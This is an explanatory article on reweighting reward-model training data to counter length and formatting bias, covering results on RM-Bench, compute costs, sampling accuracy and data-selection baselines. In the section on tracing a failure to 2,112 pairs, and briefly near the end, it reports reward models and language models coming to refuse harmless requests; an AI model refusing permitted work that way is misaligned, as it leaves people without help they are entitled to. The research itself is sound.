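A reward model scores an answer to a prompt with a single number, the reward. Developers use reward models to train language models to give high-scoring answers more often, and to pick the best of several answers to the same prompt.

A reward model learns from preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt, an answer that a person or another AI system chose, and an answer that they rejected. If f is the reward for the chosen answer minus the reward for the rejected one, the standard Bradley–Terry model puts the probability of that choice at 1/(1 + e^(−f)). The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

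loss = log(1 + e^(−f))

A gap of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88% and a loss of 0.13. The loss is 0.69 with no gap and 2.13 if the rejected answer scores 2 points higher. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap, and can do so through any feature of the text that helps distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones.

Length is one such feature. Wang and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which the longer answer was chosen in 56 to 63% of pairs, depending on the dataset. Reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and reward, and language models trained on that reward write longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that this kind of training works, to a surprising extent, by making answers longer.

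### Separating style from substance

Wang and colleagues measured the bias with *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,327 prompts. Each prompt has a correct answer and an incorrect one, and the errors are often subtle. In one example, a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat received a reward of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the reward only to 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong sentence received 4.66.

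Liu and colleagues prepared every answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing each style of the correct answer with each style of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three groups.

| Split | Style of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Easy | Longer or more formatted than the incorrect answer |
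| Normal | Same as the incorrect answer |
| Hard | Shorter or less formatted than the incorrect answer |

Random guessing would score 50% on each split. A model that relied only on style would get every Easy comparison right and every Hard one wrong. A model unaffected by style would score about the same on all three splits, so a gap between Easy and Hard indicates style bias. The Normal score is the best measure of how well a model judges content. When Liu and colleagues released the benchmark, the model with the highest overall score got 89.0% on Easy and 46.6% on Hard.

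### Setting the targets

Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B Instruct, an open language model from Google, as a reward model on 74,508 preference pairs from the dataset introduced in *Skywork-Reward* (2024). They then estimated the susceptibility of the model's RM-Bench losses to each pair.

The simpler version had three observables, the average losses on Easy, Normal and Hard. The target was (2, −1, −2), which means raising the Easy loss while lowering the other two. Raising the Easy loss makes sense because a biased model gets some of those comparisons right only by preferring the longer answer, an advantage it would lose if it stopped using length.

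The other version had fifteen observables, one for each split in each of five categories: chat, code, mathematics, harmful prompts that a model should refuse, and harmless prompts that sound alarming. In every category, the target was to raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss by the same amount, and to leave the Normal loss unchanged. The target shifts were larger for chat and code than for the other categories.

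The researchers trained Gemma again with the new weights, using five random seeds for each target, and compared these runs with five ordinary ones. They also tested the models on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark they had not used to calculate the weights.

### Less bias, similar judgement

| Accuracy (%) | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
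|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three observables | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen observables | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three observables, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0, which shrank the gap between them from 45 points to 17. Both accuracy changes have standard errors of less than 1.5 points, so they are very unlikely to be due to the random seeds. Overall accuracy fell by 0.4 points and the RewardBench 2 score by 1.4.

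The fifteen-observable target raised accuracy on Hard by 10.2 points and overall accuracy by 1.7, but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3. The overall gain came almost entirely from Hard, where accuracy rose by more than it fell on Easy. Accuracy on Normal rose by only 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.5.

These averages hide large differences between categories. With three observables, the chat scores became almost independent of style, at 65.5% on Easy and 65.9% on Hard, compared with 90.5% and 29.9% before. In code, the same weights had almost no effect, and Hard accuracy stayed at about 29%. The fifteen-observable target gave the best sign of improved judgement, raising Normal accuracy in chat by 4.5 points. But chat has only 129 prompts, and Normal accuracy fell slightly in code, mathematics and the harmful prompts.

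Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in every pair with a negative weight, 5.3% of pairs when they used three observables and 18.1% when they used fifteen. Training on so many reversed preferences could be one reason for the larger fall on RewardBench 2, but the researchers did not test this by leaving those pairs out.

A milder setting did much less harm. With the target (4, −1, −2) and less than half the strength, Hard accuracy rose by 9.2 points and overall accuracy by 0.5, while RewardBench 2 fell by 0.2, well within the margin of error. The fifteen-observable target produced nearly the same improvement on Hard, but with a measurable loss on RewardBench 2.

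### Could length alone explain the weights?

A developer might get similar results with much less computation by giving less weight to pairs in which the chosen answer is longer. Wang and colleagues found that length was the strongest simple pattern in the three-observable weights, with a correlation of −0.228 between a pair's weight and how many more words the chosen answer had than the rejected one. Weights also correlated with bullet points and headings, but these correlations nearly disappeared among pairs of similar length, so the weights mainly countered length rather than formatting.

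A correlation of −0.228 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the weights. To see whether the rest mattered, the researchers trained a model with weights based on length alone. Hard accuracy rose by 30 points to 72.0%, but Easy accuracy fell by 41 points to 46.3%, so the model was biased against long answers. Its RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points, while patterning lowered the score by 1.5 points in the same single-run comparison.

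This baseline used length very aggressively, though. When the length difference between the chosen and rejected answers was one standard deviation above average, the pair's weight was about −1.5, so the researchers reversed the preference and counted it one and a half times. At one standard deviation below average, the weight was about 3.4. A straight line fitted to patterning's own weights against length difference is about 19 times less steep than the baseline's. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune this baseline and that a gentler version might work better. Their test therefore rules out one crude rule, but we still don't know whether patterning beats a well-tuned correction for length.

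The weights did match human judgement on OffsetBias, a dataset that other researchers had built to counter this kind of bias. Patterning gave the roughly 8,300 training pairs from OffsetBias more weight than average. It gave less weight to the 22,624 pairs from the Magpie Ultra dataset, which surprised Wang and colleagues because those pairs looked reasonable. They concluded that the pairs were generally helpful but improved Easy more than Hard. Some of the rejected answers also contain stray formatting tags, which may make them so easy to recognise that a model learns little from them about subtle errors.

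### Tracing a failure to 2,112 pairs

As a side effect, the three-observable target reduced accuracy on the harmless but alarming prompts, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct answer to these prompts is a helpful reply, and the incorrect one is a refusal. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on the Easy version and from 92.2% to 75.4% on the Normal version. A language model trained with this reward might learn to refuse harmless requests.

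Wang and colleagues suspected that the new weights had penalised long answers too broadly, since a helpful reply is usually much longer than a refusal. They searched the training data for refusals, using phrases such as "I cannot help", and found 3,466 pairs in which only the rejected answer was a refusal. These pairs had an average weight of 0.51, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset.

In 2,112 of these pairs, the chosen answer was also more than twice as long as the refusal. Their average weight was 0.27, and 27% had negative weights, which trained the model to score the refusal above the helpful reply. Length explained about 60% of the reduction in weight. Other pairs with similarly large length differences had an average weight of 0.56, so the refusals themselves seem to have lowered the weights further.

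To test the explanation, the researchers set the weights of these 2,112 pairs back to 1, left the others as they were, and trained five more models.

| Change from ordinary training (points) | Patterning | With 2,112 weights set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming prompts, Easy | −44.1 | −13.3 |
| Alarming prompts, Normal | −16.8 | −4.5 |
| All prompts, Hard | +14.2 | +14.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | −1.4 | −1.4 |

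This removed about two-thirds of the damage without weakening the correction for bias. The researchers changed only the weights of these pairs, which make up less than 3% of the dataset, so the result is good evidence that the pairs caused most of the problem. It also shows a practical advantage of reweighting. Each weight belongs to a particular example, so when something goes wrong, a developer can look for the examples responsible.

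The fifteen-observable target avoided most of the same damage without manual repair. Accuracy on the Easy version of the alarming prompts fell by only 1.7 points. But the repaired three-observable weights may be the better option. They gained about 1.3 points on average across the three splits, close to the 1.7-point gain from fifteen observables, and they lost much less on RewardBench 2. In either case, the researchers could correct the problem only because RM-Bench had a separate category where they could see it.

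### Comparison with SteerRM

Patterning requires about 2,000 GPU-hours of sampling as well as retraining, but a competing method needs neither. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, used sparse autoencoders to find the features of a reward model's internal activity that respond to formatting. They generated 500 pairs of answers with the same wording, one with Markdown and one without, and selected ten features that were consistently more active on the formatted version. They then set those features to zero whenever the model scored an answer.

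This raised Hard accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, with a largest gain of 10.3. When Sun and colleagues took the formatted and plain answers from RM-Bench itself, one model gained 13.2 points. Wang and colleagues call this the strongest result reported for SteerRM and describe their own gain of 14.2 points as comparable.

But SteerRM has produced larger gains. Sun and colleagues also took the features they had found in one reward model and removed them from others. One of those models gained 14.2 points on Hard and 0.6 overall. Another gained 28.4 on Hard but lost 6.5 overall, because its accuracy on Easy fell sharply. The two groups used different reward models, so we can't tell from these figures which method is better.

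A large gain on Hard also means little by itself. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues measured the average difference in internal activity between formatted and plain answers, and subtracted it from the model's activity every time. This gave one model the opposite bias. Its Hard accuracy rose from 47.3% to 81.5%, but its Easy accuracy fell to 20.8% and its overall accuracy to 52.1%, barely above chance.

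More and better data can improve all three splits at once. An 8-billion-parameter model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), trained on a much larger curated dataset, scored 93.5% on Hard.

### Reusing the weights on other models

The weights would be more useful if a developer could calculate them once and apply them to several models. Wang and colleagues used the weights from Gemma 2 9B to train three other models, without computing new susceptibilities. Each figure is the average change over five seeds.

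| Model | Observables | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3 | +16.0 | −1.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 15 | +8.3 | −1.0 | −6.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3 | +13.6 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15 | +6.7 | +2.1 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | +2.8 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | +1.9 | −1.4 | −4.8 |

The three-observable weights calculated on one Gemma model worked about as well on another Gemma model three times its size. A developer could therefore do the compute-intensive measurement on a small model before training a large one. This would be just as useful for a capability target, if patterning worked for one.

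The weights had much less effect on Llama, which gained 2.8 points with a standard error of 1.6. SteerRM gained 9.2 points on a Llama-based reward model using features found in that model. The fifteen-observable weights were an especially poor choice for Llama, because they lowered its RewardBench 2 score about as much as Gemma's but gave almost none of the benefit on Hard. The weights must therefore reflect something about the Gemma models as well as the training data.

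All these results come from one group, and nobody appears to have published a replication since September. Other researchers are working on related problems. *BiasReducer* (2026) evaluates a different method on the Hard split and on seven other biases, including sycophancy and an authoritative tone. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses another way of weighting training data for reward models. Luo and colleagues used the BIF as a second measure of influence in their experiments on rewriting answers, but not for patterning.

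Nobody has yet tried patterning on biases that are harder to separate from quality. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that simple linear changes to a reward model's internal activity can reduce some biases but have limited success with more complex ones. Wang and colleagues likewise expect sycophancy to be a harder target than length, because a benchmark can vary an answer's length without changing its content.

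### Did the reward model become more capable?

A reward model with better judgement could help produce a better language model, so an improvement here would be relevant to capabilities. But the study is only weak evidence about capabilities, because Wang and colleagues were trying to correct a bias. They chose a target that raised the loss on one of the three splits, whereas a capability target would lower the loss on all three.

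The evaluation also favoured the method, because the researchers used RM-Bench to define the target, to help choose how strongly to apply the method, and to test whether it had worked. They never trained on the benchmark's answers, so the model could not have memorised them. But the weights might suit these 1,327 prompts better than others of the same kind. The researchers could have checked this by calculating the weights from half of the prompts and testing on the other half.

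RewardBench 2 is a better test of general ability. For most of its prompts, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, and about 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. The skills it tests include factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and following precise instructions. Wang and colleagues looked at RewardBench 2 scores when choosing their targets and strengths, so the test was not fully independent. This should have made the scores better than they would be on a completely new test, but the scores still fell for both of the main targets.

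It is hard to say how much those losses would matter in practice. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to select the best of 16 answers to questions in areas such as mathematics and coding. The correlation between the models' RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the answers they selected was 0.87, so a fall of 4.3 points would probably make a reward model somewhat worse at selecting answers.

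The relationship was much weaker when they used reward models to train a language model. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models if the reward models came from the same model family and had learned from similar prompts. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and the performance of the resulting language models, but it came from only four reward models and was not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues did not train a language model with their corrected reward model, so they could not check whether doing so would lead to shorter or better answers.

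## What does it cost, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

Most of the compute for patterning goes to measuring the susceptibilities, which took Wang and colleagues about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips for the 9-billion-parameter reward model.

The measurement also relies on several approximations. If these make every change in weight too large or too small by the same factor, the developer can adjust the strength of the reweighting and retrain. Adjusting the strength can't correct errors that change which examples gain weight and which lose it.

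### Where the computation goes

Recording the loss on every example at every draw takes almost all of the computation, and the SGLD steps take very little. Wang and Murfet measure computation in forward passes, each of which runs one example through the network once. They count a backward pass, which computes the gradient for training, as three forward passes.

| | Small transformer | Reward model |
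|---|---|---|
| Draws | 1,200 | 400 |
| Separate SGLD runs | 16 (one per head) | 1 |
| Forward passes to score one example | 19,200 | 400 |
| Forward passes to train on it once | 3 | 3 |
| Examples scored | about 400,000 | 74,508 |
| Total for scoring | 7.7 billion | 30 million |
| Total for training | 15 million | 220,000 |
| Scoring divided by training | about 500 | about 130 |

Wang and Murfet report the totals for the small transformer. The ratio for the reward model is calculated from the published settings, and Wang and colleagues do not report it. It assumes one pass through the data, as in their training run. Including the SGLD steps and the benchmark answers raises the ratio to about 140. If scoring and training used the chips equally efficiently, one training run would take about 14 GPU-hours.

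The figure of 500 for the small transformer understates the computation needed to score a whole training set. Wang and Murfet scored only enough text for 4,000 of the original 50,000 training steps, or 8%. Scoring the whole set would have taken about 6,400 times as much computation as training.

The reward model's ratio is lower mainly because of its observables. Each attention head needs its own SGLD run, but a single run is enough for any number of benchmark losses. Performance targets therefore take less compute than structural ones.

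### Does the relative cost fall as models grow?

Wang and Murfet expect the method to need less compute relative to training as models get larger. Developers who use compute efficiently increase the training data roughly in proportion to model size. Training compute depends on the product of the two, so it grows roughly with the square of model size. The compute needed to score a fixed set of examples grows only in proportion to model size.

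As models and their training sets grow, scoring a fixed set of examples takes less computation relative to training. Suppose scoring a model's full training set takes 133 times as much computation as training the model. A model 100 times larger, trained on 100 times as much data, takes 10,000 times as much computation to train. Scoring the original examples takes only 100 times as much as before, so the ratio falls from 133 to 1.33. But those examples make up 1% of the new training data. If the developer scores all of the new data, the ratio stays at 133, however large the model becomes.

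A fixed sample may be enough to study how a model works. Wang and Murfet mapped the small transformer's susceptibilities at one point in training with about 40 million forward passes, less than three times the computation used to train it. Patterning takes more computation because every example needs a weight. With 400 draws, scoring 0.75% of the training data takes as much computation as one pass of training on all of it.

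The reward model differs because larger models can learn from the same preference pairs. The computation for training and for scoring then grows in proportion to model size, so the ratio between them again stays the same. Scoring may still be practical, since training a reward model takes far less computation than training the language model it starts from.

For structural targets, the cost also depends on the number of heads. Wang and Murfet point out that in the Pythia models, the number of components grows much more slowly than the square of model size. The relative cost falls only if the number of components grows more slowly than model size itself, which is usually true of transformers too. Doubling the width of each layer roughly doubles the number of heads, if each head stays the same size, but quadruples the number of weights. Wang and Murfet also got similar results in the small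 transformer after leaving out many heads.

Even if scoring took no compute, developers who reweight the data from the start of training would still have to train the model twice, because they need a trained model to measure first.

### Three ways to score less

Wang and Murfet suggest training a second model to predict susceptibilities. A developer might score 0.1% of the data with 400 draws, using about 13% as much compute as training the main model, and then train the predictor on those scores. If the predictor were 100 times smaller than the main model, running it once on the remaining data would add about 0.3%. This would avoid most of the compute needed to score all the data directly, but nobody has shown that such a predictor would be accurate enough for patterning. It would have to learn more than surface features such as length, which explained only about 5% of the variation in the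 reward model's weights.

Another option is to score the data with a small model and reuse the resulting data weights for a larger one, as Wang and colleagues did within the Gemma family. Scoring with the 9-billion-parameter model took about a third of the computation that the 27-billion-parameter model would have needed, but still about 44 times as much as training the larger model once. With 400 draws, the scoring model would have to be about 130 times smaller than the final model for scoring to take no more computation than training the final model.

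Developers could also reweight the data only during critical periods. Wang and Murfet suggest that once a structure has started to form, ordinary data may be enough to complete it. They note that structures seem to develop on a logarithmic time scale, so the interventions could become less frequent as training continues. For the small transformer, scoring the data for one 500-step period would still take about 64 times as much computation as the full training run. Developers would also have to find the right period, because extra weight at the wrong time can delay the structure it is meant to encourage.

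### How accurate is the sampling?

In theory, a continuous random walk with the right mixture of downhill movement and noise visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. A computer has to take separate steps, which changes these proportions. Some sampling methods correct the error by accepting or rejecting each move, but that requires computing the loss on all the data. SGLD skips the correction to save computation. The original method shrinks the steps over time, but researchers usually keep them constant. *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh, 2015) analyses the bias that remains at a constant step size, however long the walk continues.

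A single direction in weight space shows how the bias arises. Suppose the posterior there is a bell curve with variance 1/k, so a large k means a steep direction. Let ε be the step size and s² the variance that small batches add to the gradient. The walk settles at a variance of

(1/k) × (1 + εs²/4) / (1 − εk/4)

The numerator contains the error from using small batches, and the denominator contains the error from taking discrete steps. Without the batch error, the variance is 0.5% too large when εk is 0.02 and twice the correct value when εk is 2. When εk is 4 or more, the walk never settles.

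The error inflates estimates more in steep directions than in flat ones, so it can change the direction of the reweighting as well as its size. Suppose two documents both have a true susceptibility of −0.05, one through a flat direction with εk = 0.02 and the other through a steep direction with εk = 2. The estimates would be about −0.05 and −0.10, so the second document would wrongly seem twice as helpful as the first.

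Smaller steps reduce the bias, but the walk needs more of them to cover the same distance. In the bracket experiment, larger steps made the sampling unstable, so Wang and Murfet used very small ones and took 5,000 draws in each of four chains. Mathematicians are still working out how quickly the bias shrinks, and *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (2026) proves new bounds on it. In a standard earlier approach, the bound on the error from small batches is proportional to the square root of the step size, so steps 100 times smaller reduce that bound only tenfold.

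Most existing guarantees for SGLD also don't cover neural networks, as *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) explains. They typically limit how fast the gradient can grow as the weights move away from a solution, and even a network of stacked linear layers violates this limit. With a loss of w⁴ and a step size of 0.01, the downhill part of an SGLD step takes w from 1 to 0.98, toward the minimum at 0. But it takes w from 20 to −140, and the next step takes it much further away. A short SGLD run that starts near a trained solution may never reach the region where this happens.

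Hitchcock and Hoogland tested how accurately five samplers estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC). They used deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters, because the exact LLC of these networks can be calculated. The best sampler was a version of SGLD that takes smaller steps for weights whose recent gradients have been large. Wang and colleagues used this version for the reward model. The test supports their choice, but their model was nonlinear and about 90 times larger than the largest network tested. They also needed covariances for individual examples, which are harder to estimate than a single average.

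The penalty γ, which keeps the walk near the trained weights, also affects the direction. In a direction where the average training loss has curvature c, the walk's variance is 1/(nβc + γ). With the reward model's settings, nβ = 300 and γ = 50,000, the penalty matters more than the data wherever c is below about 167. For the small transformer, this threshold was 10. If nearly all of the reward model's directions are much flatter than 167, the walk spreads almost equally in all of them. The susceptibilities then approach a product of gradients, as in GradSim, and lose the curvature information that is supposed to distinguish the method.

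Using a limited number of draws adds random error. With 400 independent draws, an estimated correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.05, and halving it takes four times as many draws. Successive positions in a walk are not independent, which makes the error larger. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by taking 30 SGLD steps between draws. Random error matters most for examples with weak effects, because it can easily reverse the sign of the estimate.

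### What Elliott and Murfet proved

The definition of a susceptibility uses the true distribution of the data, which researchers never have, so they substitute a finite training set. In *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models*, Elliott and Murfet proved that the difference between the resulting estimate and the true susceptibility tends to zero as nβ grows without limit and β approaches zero. Setting β to 1/log n, as Watanabe does in related work, satisfies both conditions. Under a somewhat stronger assumption about the data, the average error also tends to zero.

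This result is important because it covers singular models, where the classical influence formula fails. The reward model's settings (nβ = 300 and β ≈ 0.004) are at least consistent with the two conditions. But the theorem describes a limit and doesn't give the error for a dataset of 74,508 pairs. It also concerns absolute error, and in a regular model the susceptibility itself shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(nβ), so a very small error could still be large relative to the susceptibility.

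The proof assumes exact samples from the posterior. Elliott and Murfet leave the error from SGLD's finite steps, finite chains and correlated samples to other work.

A finite dataset may be less of a problem for patterning than for other uses, because patterning reweights the same examples that the researcher measured. In their primer, Elliott and Murfet show that the covariance formula is exact for a given training set, however small, and for both singular and regular models. The limit theorem matters when a researcher wants to generalize to the wider distribution the examples came from.

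### From the posterior to gradient descent

Even a susceptibility estimated without error predicts the result of retraining only if gradient descent follows the posterior, which is still a hypothesis. The theory also assumes that the trained weights are at a minimum of the loss, but Elliott and Murfet note that they are only approximately at one.

Stopping training early can change the direction of the response. Suppose extra weight on an example would move the minimum by 1 unit in a direction with curvature 1, and by 1,000 units in a direction with curvature 0.001. With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent covers almost all of the first distance in 1,000 steps but only about 1% of the second, or 10 units. A calculation based on the final minimum would therefore overstate the movement in the flatter direction by a factor of about 100. This matters for the reward model, which trained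 for only about 1,200 steps.

The penalty γ also limits movement in flat directions, so a suitable value could make the local posterior behave more like a short training run. But researchers have no established rule for choosing γ to match the length of training.

A network may also end up in a different region of weight space when retrained, and the local posterior contains no information about solutions far from the measured network. This risk is probably lower for the reward model, which starts each run from the same pretrained Gemma weights, than for a network that starts from random weights.

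The bracket experiment tested the hypothesis more directly. Even a small difference between the two rules' LLCs should make the posterior strongly favour the simpler rule, but of the networks trained on the original data, many learned one rule and many learned the other. Gradient descent therefore did not follow the posterior odds, unless the LLCs were almost equal. Wang and Murfet still see retraining on altered data as further evidence for the link, because both shifts went the intended way, though this better supports forecasts of a shift's direction than of its size.

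### Far outside the linear regime

The patterning equation assumes a very small change in the data, but the weights on the reward model's training pairs changed a great deal. Every pair started with a weight of 1. The standard deviation of the new weights was 0.56 with three observables and 0.92 with fifteen, and many weights became negative.

The forecasts were also too large to take literally. For the three-observable target, the equation predicted that the average loss would rise by 2 on Easy, fall by 1 on Normal and fall by 2 on Hard. A pair has a loss of 2 only when the model scores the wrong answer about 1.9 points above the right one, and no loss can fall below zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the predicted changes are as large as the losses themselves and far larger than the variation they saw during sampling.

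In the earlier four-sample example, document A has a susceptibility of −0.05 for algebra and zero for French, and nβ is 30.

| Share of data shifted to document A | Algebra loss, forecast | Algebra loss, exact | French loss, forecast | French loss, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.100 | 1.100 | 1.100 | 1.100 |
| 1% | 1.085 | 1.085 | 1.100 | 1.100 |
| 20% | 0.800 | 0.880 | 1.100 | 1.145 |

At 20%, algebra improves by less than forecast, and French gets worse, although the forecast was for no change. A large enough change in the data can therefore cause side effects that the linear calculation misses, even with perfect estimates of every susceptibility.

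The reward model's results are consistent with errors of both kinds. The three-observable target included a lower loss on Normal, but accuracy there fell by 1.5 points. The fifteen-observable target included twice as large a change in code as in mathematics, but Hard accuracy rose by 22.7 points in mathematics and only 2.1 in code, with a standard error of 2.2 for code. Accuracy is only a rough guide to loss, but a difference this large suggests that the weights did not produce changes in the intended proportions. Sampling error or the gap between the posterior and gradient descent could also be responsible.

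Wang and colleagues conclude that experiments, not the theory, show that the direction is useful at this strength. Choosing the strength by trial and error is practical for a reward model, since each retraining takes less than 1% of the computation needed for scoring. A developer could also retrain at several low strengths and check whether the response doubles when the strength doubles. For a large language model trained from scratch, each trial would require another full training run.

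## How does it compare with the data selection methods developers already use?

Developers already select training data to make models more capable, and their usual methods take far less computation than susceptibilities do. Most of the data goes into pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of general text. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) describes how the makers of RedPajama-V2, a public collection of 113 billion web documents, sorted the documents by quality. They scored each one with a simple model, trained on Wikipedia, that predicts each word from the previous four.

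No published experiment seems to have compared the BIF or susceptibilities with existing methods for choosing pretraining or fine-tuning data. The best indirect evidence comes from a benchmark that tests other attribution methods against simpler alternatives.

### Attribution against simpler methods

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, compared random selection with five other ways of selecting pretraining data. They started from a 1-billion-parameter model that had been trained for either 10,000 or 30,000 steps. For each method, they trained the model for 200 more steps on about 100,000 examples the method had chosen from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages.

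One method was a quality classifier, a small model that grades how educational a document is. It takes no account of the model in training or of any particular task. The other four look for documents related to a set of target examples, in this case passages from a word-prediction test called LAMBADA:

- Word matching ranks documents by the words they share with the targets.
- Representation similarity compares the model's internal activity on a document with its activity on the targets.
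- Gradient similarity compares the directions in which the document and the targets would push the weights. If the directions agree, training on the document should also lower the loss on the targets.
- MATES, which Yu, Das and Xiong introduced in 2024, uses a small language model to predict each document's influence, so that nobody has to measure it directly for the whole collection.

The scores are average accuracies on seven tests of science knowledge, reading and common sense.

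| Method | 10,000-step model (%) | 30,000-step model (%) | Total computation (random = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 46.73 | 49.83 | 1 |
| Word matching | 47.49 | 50.26 | 1 |
| Representation similarity | 47.54 | 50.23 | 4.3 |
| Gradient similarity | 47.56 | 50.26 | 11 |
| MATES | 47.76 | 50.13 | 1.13 |
| Quality classifier | 47.73 | 50.63 | 1.07 |

Every method beat random selection, but none by much more than a point. The quality classifier nearly tied with MATES on the younger model and did best on the older one. Gradient similarity, the method in this table most similar to the BIF, took about ten times as much computation as the classifier and improved on random selection by less.

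Some of these differences may be due to chance. Each method also added some randomness to its choices to keep the data varied, and the table shows the amount that worked best for each. With too much or too little randomness, the attribution methods could do worse than random selection. The runs were also short, and Jiao and colleagues expect gradient similarity and MATES to gain more over a long run, because a developer can recompute the scores as the model's needs change.

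In a fine-tuning comparison, gradient methods did worse than random selection. Each method chose instructions and answers to improve Llama 3 8B on three tests, targeted separately, of general knowledge, school mathematics and mixed reasoning. Average scores across the tests were 61.8% for random selection, 60.6% for gradient similarity and 61.2% for LESS, a 2024 method that also compares gradients. A weighted form of representation similarity did best, with an average of 63.0% and about half as much computation as LESS.

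Specialised classifiers also did best at finding harmful training data. The task became harder when the researchers added safe refusals of harmful requests, which resemble harmful examples in style. With Pythia-1B as the model, LESS's detection score fell from 0.704 to 0.515 because it wrongly flagged many refusals as harmful. The score of WildGuard, a classifier built to recognise unsafe text, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817.

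Attribution did better at tracing facts to their source. Jiao and colleagues altered names in the evidence, for example by replacing Microsoft with Google, so that shared words would no longer identify the source. On Pythia-1B, LESS placed half of the relevant evidence among its top 50 examples, compared with 31% for word matching and 38% for representation similarity. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, gradient similarity and representation similarity both scored about 63%. Attribution can therefore explain where a model learned something even if it is not the best way to choose further training data.

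### Mixtures and token-level selection

Developers also adjust the mixture of sources, such as web pages, code and scientific papers, without scoring individual documents. They often train small models on several mixtures and use the results to predict a good mixture for a larger model. Using a method called DoReMi, Xie, Pham and colleagues found in 2023 that a better mixture can speed up pretraining. TiKMiX, a 2026 method, uses influence estimates to update the mixture during training.

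*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) surveys this newer work. Several influence-based methods for choosing mixtures or documents have beaten their baselines at equal computation, though not in every setting. Matlin and colleagues point out that beating a baseline doesn't show which property of the data produced the gain, so the developer may have to repeat the whole measurement for the next model.

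Coalson and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC to score the training data of a 160-million-parameter language model, aiming to make the model produce less toxic text. Removing the worst 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 21%.

The document scores combined several things, including common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues therefore scored individual tokens, subtracted the influence on non-toxic text, and looked for clusters of high-scoring tokens. They penalised these tokens, about 2% of the total, during pretraining. Toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level in models with up to 1 billion parameters, with little harm to fluency.

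This effect is much larger than any in the DATE-LM comparison, although it concerns a narrow behaviour. It suggests that influence scores can be useful when developers apply them at the right level of detail. But the experiment did not test whether the same property of text would work in another collection, or whether a token classifier that needs little compute would do as well when the comparison includes EK-FAC's compute.

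Other results are less encouraging. Luo and colleagues cite two studies in which deleting or reweighting influence-selected examples worked little better than doing the same to random ones. In their own test on safety refusals, doubling the weight of the examples predicted to help most slightly lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on harmful jailbreak prompts, from 0.792 to 0.779. Rewriting the same examples with safer answers again worked better, raising the score to 0.880, though the model also refused more harmless requests.

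Simple filters can also fail. Matlin and colleagues cite experiments in which selecting text by its similarity to a reference collection did no better than random selection. In other experiments they cite, models with up to 9 billion parameters eventually learned more from unfiltered text than from filtered text. The filtered set was so small that training had to repeat it many times. If a developer filters 100 billion tokens down to 10 billion but trains on 50 billion, the model sees each document five times. Patterning keeps every document, which should reduce this repetition, but a document with a weight close to zero contributes almost nothing.

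### Computation, scale and transfer

The benchmark's computation figures also indicate how much work it takes to score one example. They are consistent with scoring ten candidates for every one selected. Computing the gradient on an example takes about as much work as training on it once, so gradient similarity adds 10 units of work to the 1 unit for training. Representation similarity needs only a forward pass, which takes about a third as much work, so it adds 3.3 units. The other figures in this table follow from the same reasoning and assume 400 draws for the BIF, as in the reward-model experiment.

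| Method | Computation to score one example (training on it once = 1) |
|---|---|
| Quality classifier | 0.007 |
| MATES | 0.013 |
| Representation similarity | 0.33 |
| Gradient similarity | 1 |
| BIF with 400 draws | 133 |

The ratios are the same per token because training and scoring both process the whole example. If the BIF had been included in the pretraining comparison, its total would have been about 1,300 times that of random selection.

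This also limits how much data each method can cover. Classifiers and simple word statistics can handle entire web collections. TrackStar, a gradient method, has covered about 3,000 times the BIF's practical limit of 50 million tokens.

Wang and Murfet propose a predictor that would estimate susceptibilities with little compute, which could narrow the difference. MATES already uses such a predictor for another measure of influence, and its benchmark result shows that the approach is practical for a 1-billion-parameter model. However, a predictor's usefulness depends on the quality of the scores it is trained to reproduce.

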